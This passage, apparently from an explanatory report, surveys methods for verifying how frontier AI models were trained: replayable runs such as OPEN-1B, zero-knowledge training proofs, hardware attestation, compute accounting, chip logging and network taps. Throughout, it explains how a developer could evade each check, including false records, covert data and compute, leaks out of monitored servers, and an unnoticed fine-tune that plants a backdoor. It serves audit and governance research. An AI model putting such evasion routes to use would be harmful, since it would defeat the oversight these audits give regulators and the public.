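Donaghy and colleagues removed that limit. In September 2026, Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, together with its data, training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for replaying steps. The run used 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs and took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of active training. A typical step processed 4.7 million tokens in 28 seconds.

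After every step, the program hashed the batches, weights, optimizer memory and gradients. The run stopped and restarted several times because of engineering problems. Each restart began from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, and the developers compared the new hashes with the old ones to validate the restart. This was a useful test of whether the cluster could reproduce its own work, but it didn't test whether other hardware could.

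The auditor's program runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one eight-GPU machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, and a home computer would need much longer. Each replay has to start from the nearest earlier checkpoint, so checking a randomly chosen step would take about half a day on an H100, and checking a full segment from one checkpoint to the next would take about a day. Replaying the whole run would take one H100 about 2.4 years.

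Making the run replayable slowed training and reduced the model's quality. The developers trained with 8-bit whole numbers because reproducible training in the usual 16-bit format was at least 1.6 times slower. The 8-bit format made training unstable during development, so they had to redesign parts of the model. After 400 billion tokens, the loss differed by about 0.2 from that of an ordinary 16-bit run on the same data in the same order. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as much text, averaged 31.9. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the short training to the overhead and to limited resources.

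### Why one figure is a few percent and another is fivefold

OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown, not counting the hashes, is relative to optimized PyTorch, which processed 1.14 million tokens per second on the same 48 chips. At that speed, the run would have taken about four days.

Hashing added about six seconds to every step, regardless of the number of machines. This was 4.9% of the step time on one machine but 21.4% on six, because six machines finished each step sooner. Over the whole run, hashing added about five and a half days. The program copied the state from the GPUs to the main processor for hashing, and the developers expect to remove nearly all of the delay by hashing on the GPUs instead.

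Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured a far smaller cost. They trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s in one machine, with and without settings that make every step repeat exactly:

| Text length in tokens | Normal step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
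| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Their problem was easier because their results only had to match on the same hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that different cards of the same type produced identical outputs once the software, the number format and the division of work were fixed. That test covered models in use, not in training, but it suggests that differences in output come from the software and the chip's design rather than from flaws in individual cards.

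Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could therefore keep Nvidia's fast routines and restrict only the few whose order of addition varied. Most of the extra time came from the part of the gradient calculation that handles attention, which relates words to one another. Fixing the choice of matrix routine added about 0.8% to the time, and communication between the chips added almost nothing.

RepOps has to give the same answer on an Apple laptop as on an Nvidia chip, so it can't add numbers in whatever order is fastest on the Nvidia chip. With 16-bit numbers on one machine, it used 3.3% of the chips' theoretical capacity, compared with 40.5% for PyTorch. Switching to 8-bit whole numbers raised RepOps's share to 5.9%. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter and the library can use the chip's fast circuits.

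The fivefold figure may understate the slowdown. It compares 8-bit training with 16-bit PyTorch, and when both used 16-bit numbers, the slowdown on six machines was 8.8-fold. The cluster also had a slow network, which slowed PyTorch more because it spent less time calculating. On a single machine, where the network had no effect, 8-bit RepOps had a 6.8-fold slowdown relative to PyTorch.

Neither slowdown is fixed. Xia and colleagues also needed matching results only on the same type of chip, but their fixed order of addition added 49.9% to training time for a 7-billion-weight model at a text length of 2,048, compared with the 1.6% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured. Software probably explains much of the gap, though one group was fine-tuning and the set-ups differed in other ways. *EasyScale* (2022) reports identical training results across three types of Nvidia GPU with less than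 1% extra time on some models, including the language model BERT. Those chips have much more in common with one another than with an Apple GPU, but the result shows that matching results across different hardware doesn't always slow training by a factor of five.

The 1.6% to 8.2% range might not hold for the largest runs. Developers often split each layer across several chips, which then have to add their results together. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the usual fast method for this wasn't repeatable for large messages, and that the repeatable alternatives cut communication speed by 64% or 89%. They estimate that the faster alternative could make each training step 6% to 10% longer, and propose a custom routine to avoid this. Despite the engineering work involved, at least one leading developer, DeepSeek, made its whole training system for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic, according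 to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

A regulator that can obtain the developer's type of chip may therefore need to impose only a small slowdown. But it might also need the same number of chips, connected in the same way, because the layout of the cluster affects rounding too. OPEN-1B's developers accepted a much larger slowdown so that an outsider with one device could check their work.

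### What a single hash can prove

To prove that Gensyn trained the model as declared, people would have to replay all 80,957 steps and find that each one matches. They would also have to confirm that the first step starts from the weights the seed produces and that each segment begins where the previous one ended. Donaghy and colleagues write that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that they trained the model as they declared, but a hash can only show whether a record has changed since it was hashed, and Gensyn could have hashed a false record.

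Outsiders could verify the OPEN-1B run in full, but there is no public evidence so far that they have. Donaghy and colleagues don't say how many steps outsiders have replayed, and no public count appears to exist. The only checks they report are their own comparisons at the restarts.

The plan is for many volunteers to replay different parts of the run. It has 810 segments, so 810 people with an H100 each could finish in a day or two if they coordinated. If each person picked a segment at random, about 37% of the segments would remain unchecked after 810 replays. Checking every segment this way would take about 5,900 replays in total on average, more than seven times the work of one complete replay.

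The volunteers' reports also need checking. Gensyn, or anyone else with an interest in the result, could pose as a volunteer and approve a segment without replaying it. If a tenth of the volunteers were dishonest and each segment had one randomly assigned volunteer, about 81 segments would not be checked by an honest volunteer. With three volunteers per segment, the expected number falls below one, but the work triples. False accusations are less of a problem because the data and checkpoints are public, so anyone can replay the disputed segment. A search like Verde's could then narrow the dispute to one operation.

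Even if every step matched, the auditors would still be relying on the developer's software. Gensyn designed the scheme, trained the model and wrote the auditing program. It also has a commercial interest in the method, because its business involves training on computers that customers have no reason to trust. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps "proprietary". If auditors can run the library but not inspect it, they can't rule out that it does something undeclared. For example, a routine that slightly changed certain gradients would do so identically in training and in the audit, so every hash would match.

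An independent group could close this gap by writing its own library that follows the same rules and replaying some of the steps with it. For that, Gensyn would have to publish the exact order of every sum and all its other rounding conventions, since a single difference could change the hash. Microsoft's RepDL, an earlier open-source library that also fixes the order of operations, shows that such software doesn't have to be secret.

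## Proofs that keep the weights and data secret

Gensyn published everything an auditor needs to replay OPEN-1B, but most developers treat their weights and training data as trade secrets, and some of the data may be personal. An ordinary replay requires the auditor to have both the weights and the data, though AFTUNE avoids this by replaying inside an enclave on the developer's machines.

A developer can show an auditor that it trained a model as declared, without revealing the weights or data, in two main ways. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer trains the model and then produces a file that the auditor can check to confirm that the declared computation was carried out. With hardware attestation, a protected part of a chip records what the chip ran and signs the record with a key that the developer can't access. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics and takes a great deal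 of computation. Attestation usually takes much less, but the auditor has to trust the chip.

### Checking a calculation without seeing it

An honest developer's proof must pass, a false claim must have a negligible chance of passing, and the auditor must learn nothing except that the claim is true.

Most of the work in a training step is multiplying matrices, and checking a product takes far less work than calculating it. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The developer declares that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, as a vector r, and calculates:

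- B × r = (23, 31), then A × (23, 31) = (85, 193)
- C × r = (85, 193)

The results agree, as they always do when C equals A × B. If the developer had declared 51 instead of 50, the second line would have given (85, 196). This check is known as Freivalds' algorithm. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, it takes 300 million multiplications, while multiplying the two matrices in the usual way takes a trillion.

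However, the auditor still has to see the matrices. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hides them by turning each matrix into a polynomial, to which the developer publishes a commitment. The sumcheck protocol then reduces the claim about the whole product to a claim about the polynomials' values at one random point, and the developer proves those values without revealing the polynomials. A false polynomial almost never gives the right value at a random point. For example, 2x + 1 and x + 4 agree only at x = 3, and in this system the point comes from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities. The developer gets the random numbers by hashing its own commitments, so the auditor doesn't have to be online. The commitments are secure only if nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem at this size.

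Other operations, such as the exponentials that turn a model's scores into probabilities, need a different method, which uses a public table of correct inputs and outputs. Suppose the operation is squaring, and the table holds (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The auditor takes a random number, say 10, adds ten times each output to its input, and gets 11, 42 and 93. A false pair such as (2, 5) gives 52, which isn't on the list. The developer proves that all its hidden results are on the list, without showing which entries they match. The tables of Liao and colleagues have 65,536 entries, and larger inputs have to be split into several parts.

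### One proved training step

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe how to prove LoRA fine-tuning from beginning to end:

1. Commit: before training, the developer hashes each example together with its source, licence and preprocessing, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It publishes the root, along with hashes of the starting weights and the settings.
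2. Choose the batch: either a public seed determines the examples, or the developer keeps the choice secret and proves only that each example belongs to the committed tree.
3. Prove the forward pass: the developer proves each layer's calculations, up to the loss.
4. Prove the gradient: the developer works back through the layers in the same way. In full training, each matrix product in the forward pass leads to two more here.
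5. Prove the update: the new weights and the optimizer's running averages must follow from the old ones, the gradient and the declared learning rate.
6. Link the step: the proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the update.

In the one-weight example, the developer would prove that the hidden values 0.5, 2 and 3 give a gradient of −8 and a new weight of 0.58. The auditor would see only commitments to these numbers. Liao and colleagues prove the same stages for a simpler optimizer, which does not use past gradients.

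A run of 1,024 steps produces 1,024 proofs, and each must start from the weights the previous one ended with. So that the auditor doesn't have to check them all, the developer can merge each pair of neighbouring proofs into a new proof that both are valid and that their hashes connect. Ten rounds of merging leave a single proof for the whole run. Akgül and colleagues report a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which an auditor can check in under 0.2 seconds.

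A complete chain of this kind would remove the main weakness of sampled replay, because a single false step would make the final proof fail. For full training, the developer would also have to prove that the declared seed produced the starting weights.

### What fixed-point proofs leave out

These proof systems calculate exactly with whole numbers, while GPUs round intermediate results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that Freivalds' check can reject a correct GPU result because the two sides of the check add and round in different orders.

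Most systems avoid this problem by proving a fixed-point version of the training, in which every value is a whole number of small units. Akgül and colleagues use a default unit of 1/16,384, so a weight of 0.58 becomes 9,503 units, or about 0.58002. A change of less than half a unit, about 0.00003, is rounded to zero, and they suggest units 64 times smaller for larger models. They also replace some functions with approximations and let each new weight differ from the exact formula's result by up to a set tolerance.

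The proof therefore doesn't describe exactly what the GPU did in ordinary training. If the developer releases the fixed-point weights, the proof covers the released model, but that model contains the approximations, which raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 2% to 3% in tests by Akgül and colleagues. If the developer instead releases weights from an ordinary GPU run, their hash won't match the one at the end of the proof. The auditor then knows only that a similar calculation leads to the proved weights, and small differences can grow over thousands of steps. A tolerance also leaves room for small deliberate changes, as it does in replay. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that tightening the tolerance strengthens the guarantee but makes the proof larger.

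### Data that the auditor can't read

If the data is secret, the auditor can't look through it for problems and has to decide beforehand what the developer must prove about it. Akgül and colleagues' system lets a developer prove that each pass through the data used no more than a set number of medical examples, without revealing any of them. But the count relies on labels that the developer attached, so the proof would still pass if the developer labelled medical records as general text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose running a public classifier on a random sample of the committed data as part of the proof, which means the auditor has to trust the classifier instead of the labels.

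*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) considers a bank that suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. The bank can't show the records to an auditor without risking its own privacy violation. In Sharma's protocol, the bank commits to a list of the records it has authorised. The company then proves to the auditor that it trained correctly and which of its records are on the list, without revealing the records' contents. The protocol handles only linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical models. Proving a training step on 256 records takes about 3 seconds.

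The two halves of this proof use separate commitments to the company's data, and nothing yet ensures that both cover the same records. A company could train on stolen records and commit to harmless ones for the comparison. Sharma calls this gap the most urgent problem to solve.

### How long the proofs take

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which produces a proof after each training step and doesn't require the number of steps in advance. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove one step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B's run contains would take more than two years, even for this much smaller model. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that if a developer proves every step, its work inevitably grows in proportion to the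 number of steps.

Liao and colleagues handled much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. Their system, later renamed VeriLoRA, worked on six language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using a single A100 GPU. Each training step used one example and changed only the weights that LoRA added to one matrix per layer.

| System | What was proved | Proving time | Time for commitments | Auditor's time |
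|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step, 10.1 million weights | 882 s | 218 s | 0.13 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step, 3 billion weights | 122 s | 156 s | 1.9 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step, 13 billion weights | 249 s | 554 s | 3.7 s |

Liao and colleagues don't report how long the same step takes without a proof. If it takes one second, which is plausible for a 13-billion-weight model and a text of about 2,000 tokens, the proof would take about 250 times as long as the training step, or about 800 times with the commitments. The ratio would fall somewhat over a long run if the developer could reuse its commitments to the frozen weights. Without reuse, a 1,000-step job that normally takes 17 minutes would need more than nine days of proving on one GPU.

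The auditor doesn't necessarily save time either. Under the same assumption, checking the proof of a step takes 3.7 seconds, while recomputing the step takes one second. Liao and colleagues' system produces a separate set of proofs for each step, so checking 1,000 steps would take about an hour. The benefit of the proofs is secrecy, and they would save the auditor work only if the developer combined them.

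Akgül and colleagues report much shorter proving times, from 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step on texts of 2,048 tokens. However, their formula for proof size has terms for the trainable weights and the attention calculation but none for the frozen weights, although the model also uses those to process the text. The two systems may therefore not be proving the same amount of work, so the shorter times aren't good evidence of a faster method.

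### Proving a score instead of the training

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by leaving the training out of the proof. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and a range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the developer runs the model on those texts and proves that the committed weights give the reported score.

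This requires only a forward pass, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the model trained. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. Committing to the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer can reuse that commitment in later audits. The proving times are sums of separate measurements, some of them interpolated, on artificial numbers, so they don't show how long a complete proof of a real model would take.

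Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it doesn't verify the steps that produced the weights. A developer who trained on stolen data, or added a month of undeclared training, could still produce a valid proof of the model's score. A very low loss on a particular document suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model was trained on it.

The proof can still support narrower claims. In earlier research that Liang and colleagues cite, training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A developer could prove a change of that size to a customer who had paid for it. However, the score is for a fixed-point copy of the weights, so the customer would also need to know that the model they use behaves the same way.

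### A blueprint for the largest runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to verify the full training of a model with 405 billion weights. They haven't built the system. The design combines these elements:

- Committed specification: before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the architecture and settings.
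- Network observation: devices on the cables between machines, or in their network cards, hash the data that passes through. Without them, a developer could commit to a consistent record of a computation that never took place.
- Sampled proofs: at every step, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate results per layer. The auditor later picks steps, operations and individual numbers at random, and the developer proves that these numbers follow from the committed ones.

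At the start of the run, the auditor also picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves one full training step on them. This links the specification to a computation that the developer's hardware has performed.

The proofs would cover the GPU's arithmetic. The developer would split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and prove that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded correctly. Each multiplication and addition requires proving about 90 elementary conditions, so a whole step of a 405-billion-weight model would require about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ conditions. Checking only 4,605 random entries in most matrix products, and 500 in the attention outputs, reduces this to 2.6 × 10¹³.

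Like sampling segments, sampling inside a step can miss small falsifications. If the developer falsified 1% of the entries in a product, the chance that 4,605 picks miss them all is about 10⁻²⁰. If it falsified 0.01%, that chance is 63%.

Proving a step at this sampling rate would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. In a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, the average step costs $1,000, so proving a step would cost 14 times as much as running it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore prove only ten steps this way and add 10,600 smaller checks, for about $326,000 in total. If the developer had altered 1% of the steps, the ten larger proofs would have about a 10% chance of including an altered one. The smaller checks would reach more of the altered steps, but each examines only one operation or a few layers.

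Narrower questions, such as whether a developer used undeclared data, take less computation to answer. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, about half the batches would contain data missing from the committed dataset, and checking seven random batches would reveal this 99% of the time. If it trained on 10% more data than declared, the auditor would need to check 49 batches for the same chance of detection.

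Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total overhead at 2% to 10%. They contrast this with Baker and colleagues' estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would cost about 500,000 times as much as training. Their own figure is so low because their design leaves nearly all of the computation unproved. At the proving speed and GPU price that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, proving every operation in one step would cost about $3 billion, or three million times as much as the step itself.

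Most of the overhead estimate has no large-scale measurement behind it:

| Part | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training deterministic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an improved program; a simpler one adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimate from 81 terabytes of storage |
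| Sampled proofs | About 0.3% | Estimate from an assumed proving speed |

The greatest uncertainty is whether the proofs will work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in ordinary GPU arithmetic, and that the system would have to be redesigned if this can't be done. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away. They also expect 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in an honest run of this size, and a proof that sampled one of them would fail.

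The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network decides which parts of the model process each token. It also excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and traffic between GPUs in the same machine. These are serious gaps, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning as increasingly important to leading models. They suggest extending the design to reinforcement learning by starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed rule can score.

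### Signed reports from protected hardware

Hardware attestation avoids most of this computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A security module on the device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one with the auditor. A protected area of the processor then takes measurements, such as a hash of the device's software or a count of its computations. The module signs the measurements with the private key. The auditor can use the public key to confirm that the measurements came from that device and that nobody has altered them since.

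The signature covers only what the device measured. A signed report might give the hashes of a training program, its settings and the dataset it opened. The auditor still has to find out what the program with that hash does, for instance by inspecting its source code and building it themselves.

In an optional version of Akgül and colleagues' system, an enclave signs a statement that the training program and its settings are the approved ones, and enforces the rules for choosing batches. The gradients and other intermediate results normally stay outside the enclave, so the auditor still relies on the zero-knowledge proof to show that the calculations are correct.

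An auditor who relies on a chip's signature has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and anyone who could have copied its private key. The auditor must also trust that the developer hasn't tampered with the chip, which is difficult when the developer owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who defeats the protections could forge measurements. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider may be willing to trust the chipmaker, but rival governments may not, particularly since only a few companies make the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that developing and deploying special chips for verification would take six to ten years.

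Large training runs make attestation harder because no single chip performs the whole computation. Some GPUs may never handle the input text, so they can't confirm which data the run used. The auditor would need matching reports from thousands of devices, along with evidence that the developer hadn't left any out. O'Gara and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 can encrypt its traffic with the main processor, but that protecting a job spread over several GPUs would probably also require encrypting the direct links between them.

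## Designs for auditing frontier developers

An auditor could replay every step of a declared run, find no mismatch, and still not know what else the developer trained. Researchers have designed several systems to detect any undeclared training by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. So far they have built and tested only some parts of these systems.

### Training outside the declared run

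Undeclared training can happen before, after or alongside the declared run. A developer could start from weights it had already trained, although verifying that the initial weights were random rules this out. It could keep training after the last checkpoint and release the result. Or it could train another model on other chips.

A hidden model matters even if nobody outside the company uses it, because it can write training data for the declared model. The auditor would find that data in the declaration, and every declared training step would replay correctly, but the auditor would have no record of how the hidden model was trained.

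To find a hidden model, the auditor has to account for all of the developer's computing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this compute accounting. The auditor tracks how the company uses its computing power, to confirm that it was used as described and to reduce uncertainty about undisclosed runs.

A developer with 10,000 H100 GPUs would have 900,000 chip-days to account for in a 90-day audit. If declared training accounted for 600,000 of them, serving customers for 200,000, and repairs and idle time for 60,000, then 40,000 (4.4%) would be left unexplained. If those entries were true, the developer could not have hidden a run of 100,000 chip-days, but the remainder would be enough for 28 runs the size of OPEN-1B, which used 48 chips for 29.5 days. Fine-tuning needs far less compute. The 100 steps in the main trial of Xia and colleagues took six minutes.

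The entries are also hard to check. OPEN-1B's cluster spent only 27.8 of its 29.5 days on active training, so even a fully published run has a gap of about 6% that the training steps don't explain. A developer can understate how efficiently its chips work. If it says its software reaches 30% of the chips' theoretical speed when it reaches 40%, the declared work takes only three quarters of the time claimed, and a quarter of the chip time is free for other work. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. Auditors need a way to estimate the best achievable speed of a given job on a given cluster, and the electricity it should use.

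Some of the data an audit would need already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rates cloud companies' billing records, which show chip-hours and chip types, as usable now. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has distinguished AI training from other computing jobs with 95% accuracy, but that figure comes from jobs that nobody was trying to disguise. Ansari found no systematic test against deliberate evasion and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. H100 chips already have counters that record their operations, but these are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

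Training after the declared run is easier to detect, because it changes the released weights. If the weights are public, the auditor can compare their hash with that of the audited weights. For a model that people use through a website, Brundage and colleagues suggest a statistical signature, a pattern in the model's outputs that the auditor can look for in the deployed version. Light fine-tuning might not change the pattern noticeably. A more exact check would use the audited weights to recompute some of the answers customers received. Either check has to continue after the audit, since the developer can replace the model at any time.

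### Chips that log their own work

In 2023, Shavit proposed a design in which large training runs leave traces on the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software freezes it briefly and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The software hashes the copy and keeps the hash where the developer can't change it. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in other weights just beforehand.
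2. Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
3. For every hash, the developer supplies the weights that match it and a training record that leads to those weights. Both sides check the record on a small, isolated cluster that they both trust, so the auditor never sees the data.

In a large run, each chip holds only a slice of the model. But a slice contains millions of numbers or more, and a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. The developer therefore can't explain a hash from a forbidden run by handing over the honest record of a permitted one.

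The inspections are physical because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. Shavit argues that most such attacks leave damage an inspector would see.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. One row of the table covers a projected version of Chinchilla with 280 billion weights, which would take 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At an H100's theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of having worked on the run. Each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, so in a 30-day inspection period it saves at least one with probability 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. A single inspection therefore finds evidence of the run with probability 0.298%. For a 90% chance of finding it, inspectors need:

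ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00298) ≈ 771 inspections a year

| Chips the developer owns | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 771 |
| 10 million | 77,200 |

In each case, inspectors examine just under 0.8% of the chips. The figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, because hashes from before the limit aren't evidence of a violation.

Several companies could evade detection at these numbers by each lending a few chips to a shared training run. Shavit therefore proposes sampling all the world's chips as a single stockpile. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, that would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

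The calculation assumes that a developer can't invent a training record to fit a hash. Shavit left the search for a provably secure check to later research, but pointed out that the auditor has an advantage because the developer has to commit to its record without knowing which tests it will face. Auditors can therefore keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

The design has gaps that better tests wouldn't close. Many chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody has a reliable way to tell their memory contents apart from a model's weights, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may lack the necessary security features. The chip software, the registry and the trusted clusters were all proposals when Shavit wrote. In April 2026, Ansari still classed proof of training as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.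 OPEN-1B, which appeared five months later, is a working prototype of replayable training, but it is a small model whose developer wanted people to check it.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues organise the problem into four tasks, two for declared computing and two for undeclared computing:

- confirm that models and their outputs came from the declared work
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require
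- confirm that known data centres did nothing beyond the declared work
- confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places

Replay and the conditions on training records that Baker and colleagues collected help mainly to confirm where models came from. A developer could pass every replay and still break the rules at a site the auditor doesn't know about.

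They propose six layers of verification. A full version of each layer should be able to cover all four tasks on its own.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips, and auditors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
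| Sensors such as power meters | Auditors check that the declared work adds up to the measured total | Much of the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts contradict each other | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages expose hidden projects | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

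Using several layers helps because a violation goes undetected only if every layer misses it. If three independent layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But some layers share parts. The analysis of both network taps and power readings would probably rely on small trusted clusters, so a flaw in those clusters could weaken both layers.

Baker and colleagues based the framework on published research, their own analysis and 18 interviews with experts. They say many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them, and that developers could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. The layers that rely on people could start sooner. The framework covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it wouldn't cover a short round of fine-tuning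 that plants a backdoor.

They add that a rule may be poor even if an auditor can verify compliance with it. An auditor could prove that training a model took fewer than a set number of operations, but someone would still have to show that models below that number are safe enough.

### Network taps and a sealed facility

The working paper by Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes in more detail how a system based on network taps could work. The system is meant for rival governments that don't trust each other's chips. In principle, they could add it to existing data centres using parts already on sale.

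In one design, a tap on the cable connecting a group of AI servers to the outside hashes all the traffic and sends the auditor only the hashes. The developer keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest declaring which computation each stretch of hashes belongs to. The auditor then picks hashes at random, and the developer enters the matching traffic into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. Computers there, with no open connection to the outside, repeat the declared computation and compare the result with the traffic. If everything matches, the auditor learns only which hashes passed the check.

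As with sampled replay, the number of checks needed depends on the share of false work, not on the size of the data centre. If 0.1% of the declared work were false, 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of including a false item.

Neither government would trust a facility that ran on the other's computers. Cankaya therefore proposes at least three separate clusters, one trusted by each government and one by a third party. Every cluster receives the same input, and a result leaves the facility only if the clusters agree. Within each cluster, a fast chip repeats the computation without access to the declared answer, so it can't copy that answer. A much simpler processor then compares the chip's result with the declared answer. Splitters made of fused glass fibre copy every outgoing signal so that both sides can see what leaves. The splitters contain no electronics, and either side can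 inspect them under a microscope.

A developer might try to run undeclared work on the monitored servers and send the results out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few thousand bits per second is more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a model the size of OPEN-1B with 16-bit weights would take about ten months.

Training is harder to monitor this way than everyday use of a model. When a model answers customers, a few hundred chips can work as a closed group, and the text crossing the group's boundary shows what they are doing. During training, chips across the whole cluster exchange gradients, so either the boundary has to enclose the entire cluster or taps have to cover its internal links. Those links carry so much data that the taps could probably record only random samples, and engineers are still testing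 whether simple glass splitters work reliably at such speeds.

Taps alone wouldn't reveal undeclared work that sends nothing out. To detect such work, Cankaya suggests simulating how much of the servers' memory and processing power the declared work should use, and comparing the result with the answers or gradients the servers produced. The working paper doesn't yet include a method for this because the research it would draw on is unpublished.

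Cankaya aims to keep the system's cost under 10%, and ideally under 1%, of the price of the monitored hardware, but nobody can measure the real cost until someone builds the system.

Some components have precedents. The exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to tap and record its trading network in Frankfurt, and researchers at Rice University built a switch that removes hidden signals from network traffic, though neither system had to withstand a government trying to cheat.

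### The part tested so far

The strongest experimental evidence for this system comes from tests of whether an auditor can reproduce a model's answers exactly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya tested unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs for running language models. Repeated runs produced identical bits as long as the whole set-up stayed the same, including the type of GPU and the batch size (here, the number of requests a chip processes together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the developer would need to log just one extra whole number for each pass through the model.

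An auditor can reproduce a developer's computation without the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that copies each rounding step of several Nvidia chips. It includes a four-gigabyte table of one chip function's results for every possible input. Most tests covered single blocks of a model, but the program also matched a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. Unlike Gensyn's RepOps, which imposes one order of addition on every machine, Cankaya's program lets the developer use whatever order is fastest and reproduces that order for the auditor. The program isn't yet optimised for speed, so it's unclear how often an auditor could practically use it.

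The method failed with one group of routines for models compressed to whole-number formats. These routines add partial results in whatever order the chip finishes them, so even two runs on the same machine differed. Cankaya made the results repeatable again by switching to another routine.

Exact reproduction could also expose some undeclared work. If a developer adds hidden requests to a batch, the batch size changes, which usually changes the rounding of the declared answers. In the tests, however, batch size stopped affecting the results when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so the results would not have revealed a hidden request. An auditor would need to find it through compute accounting instead.

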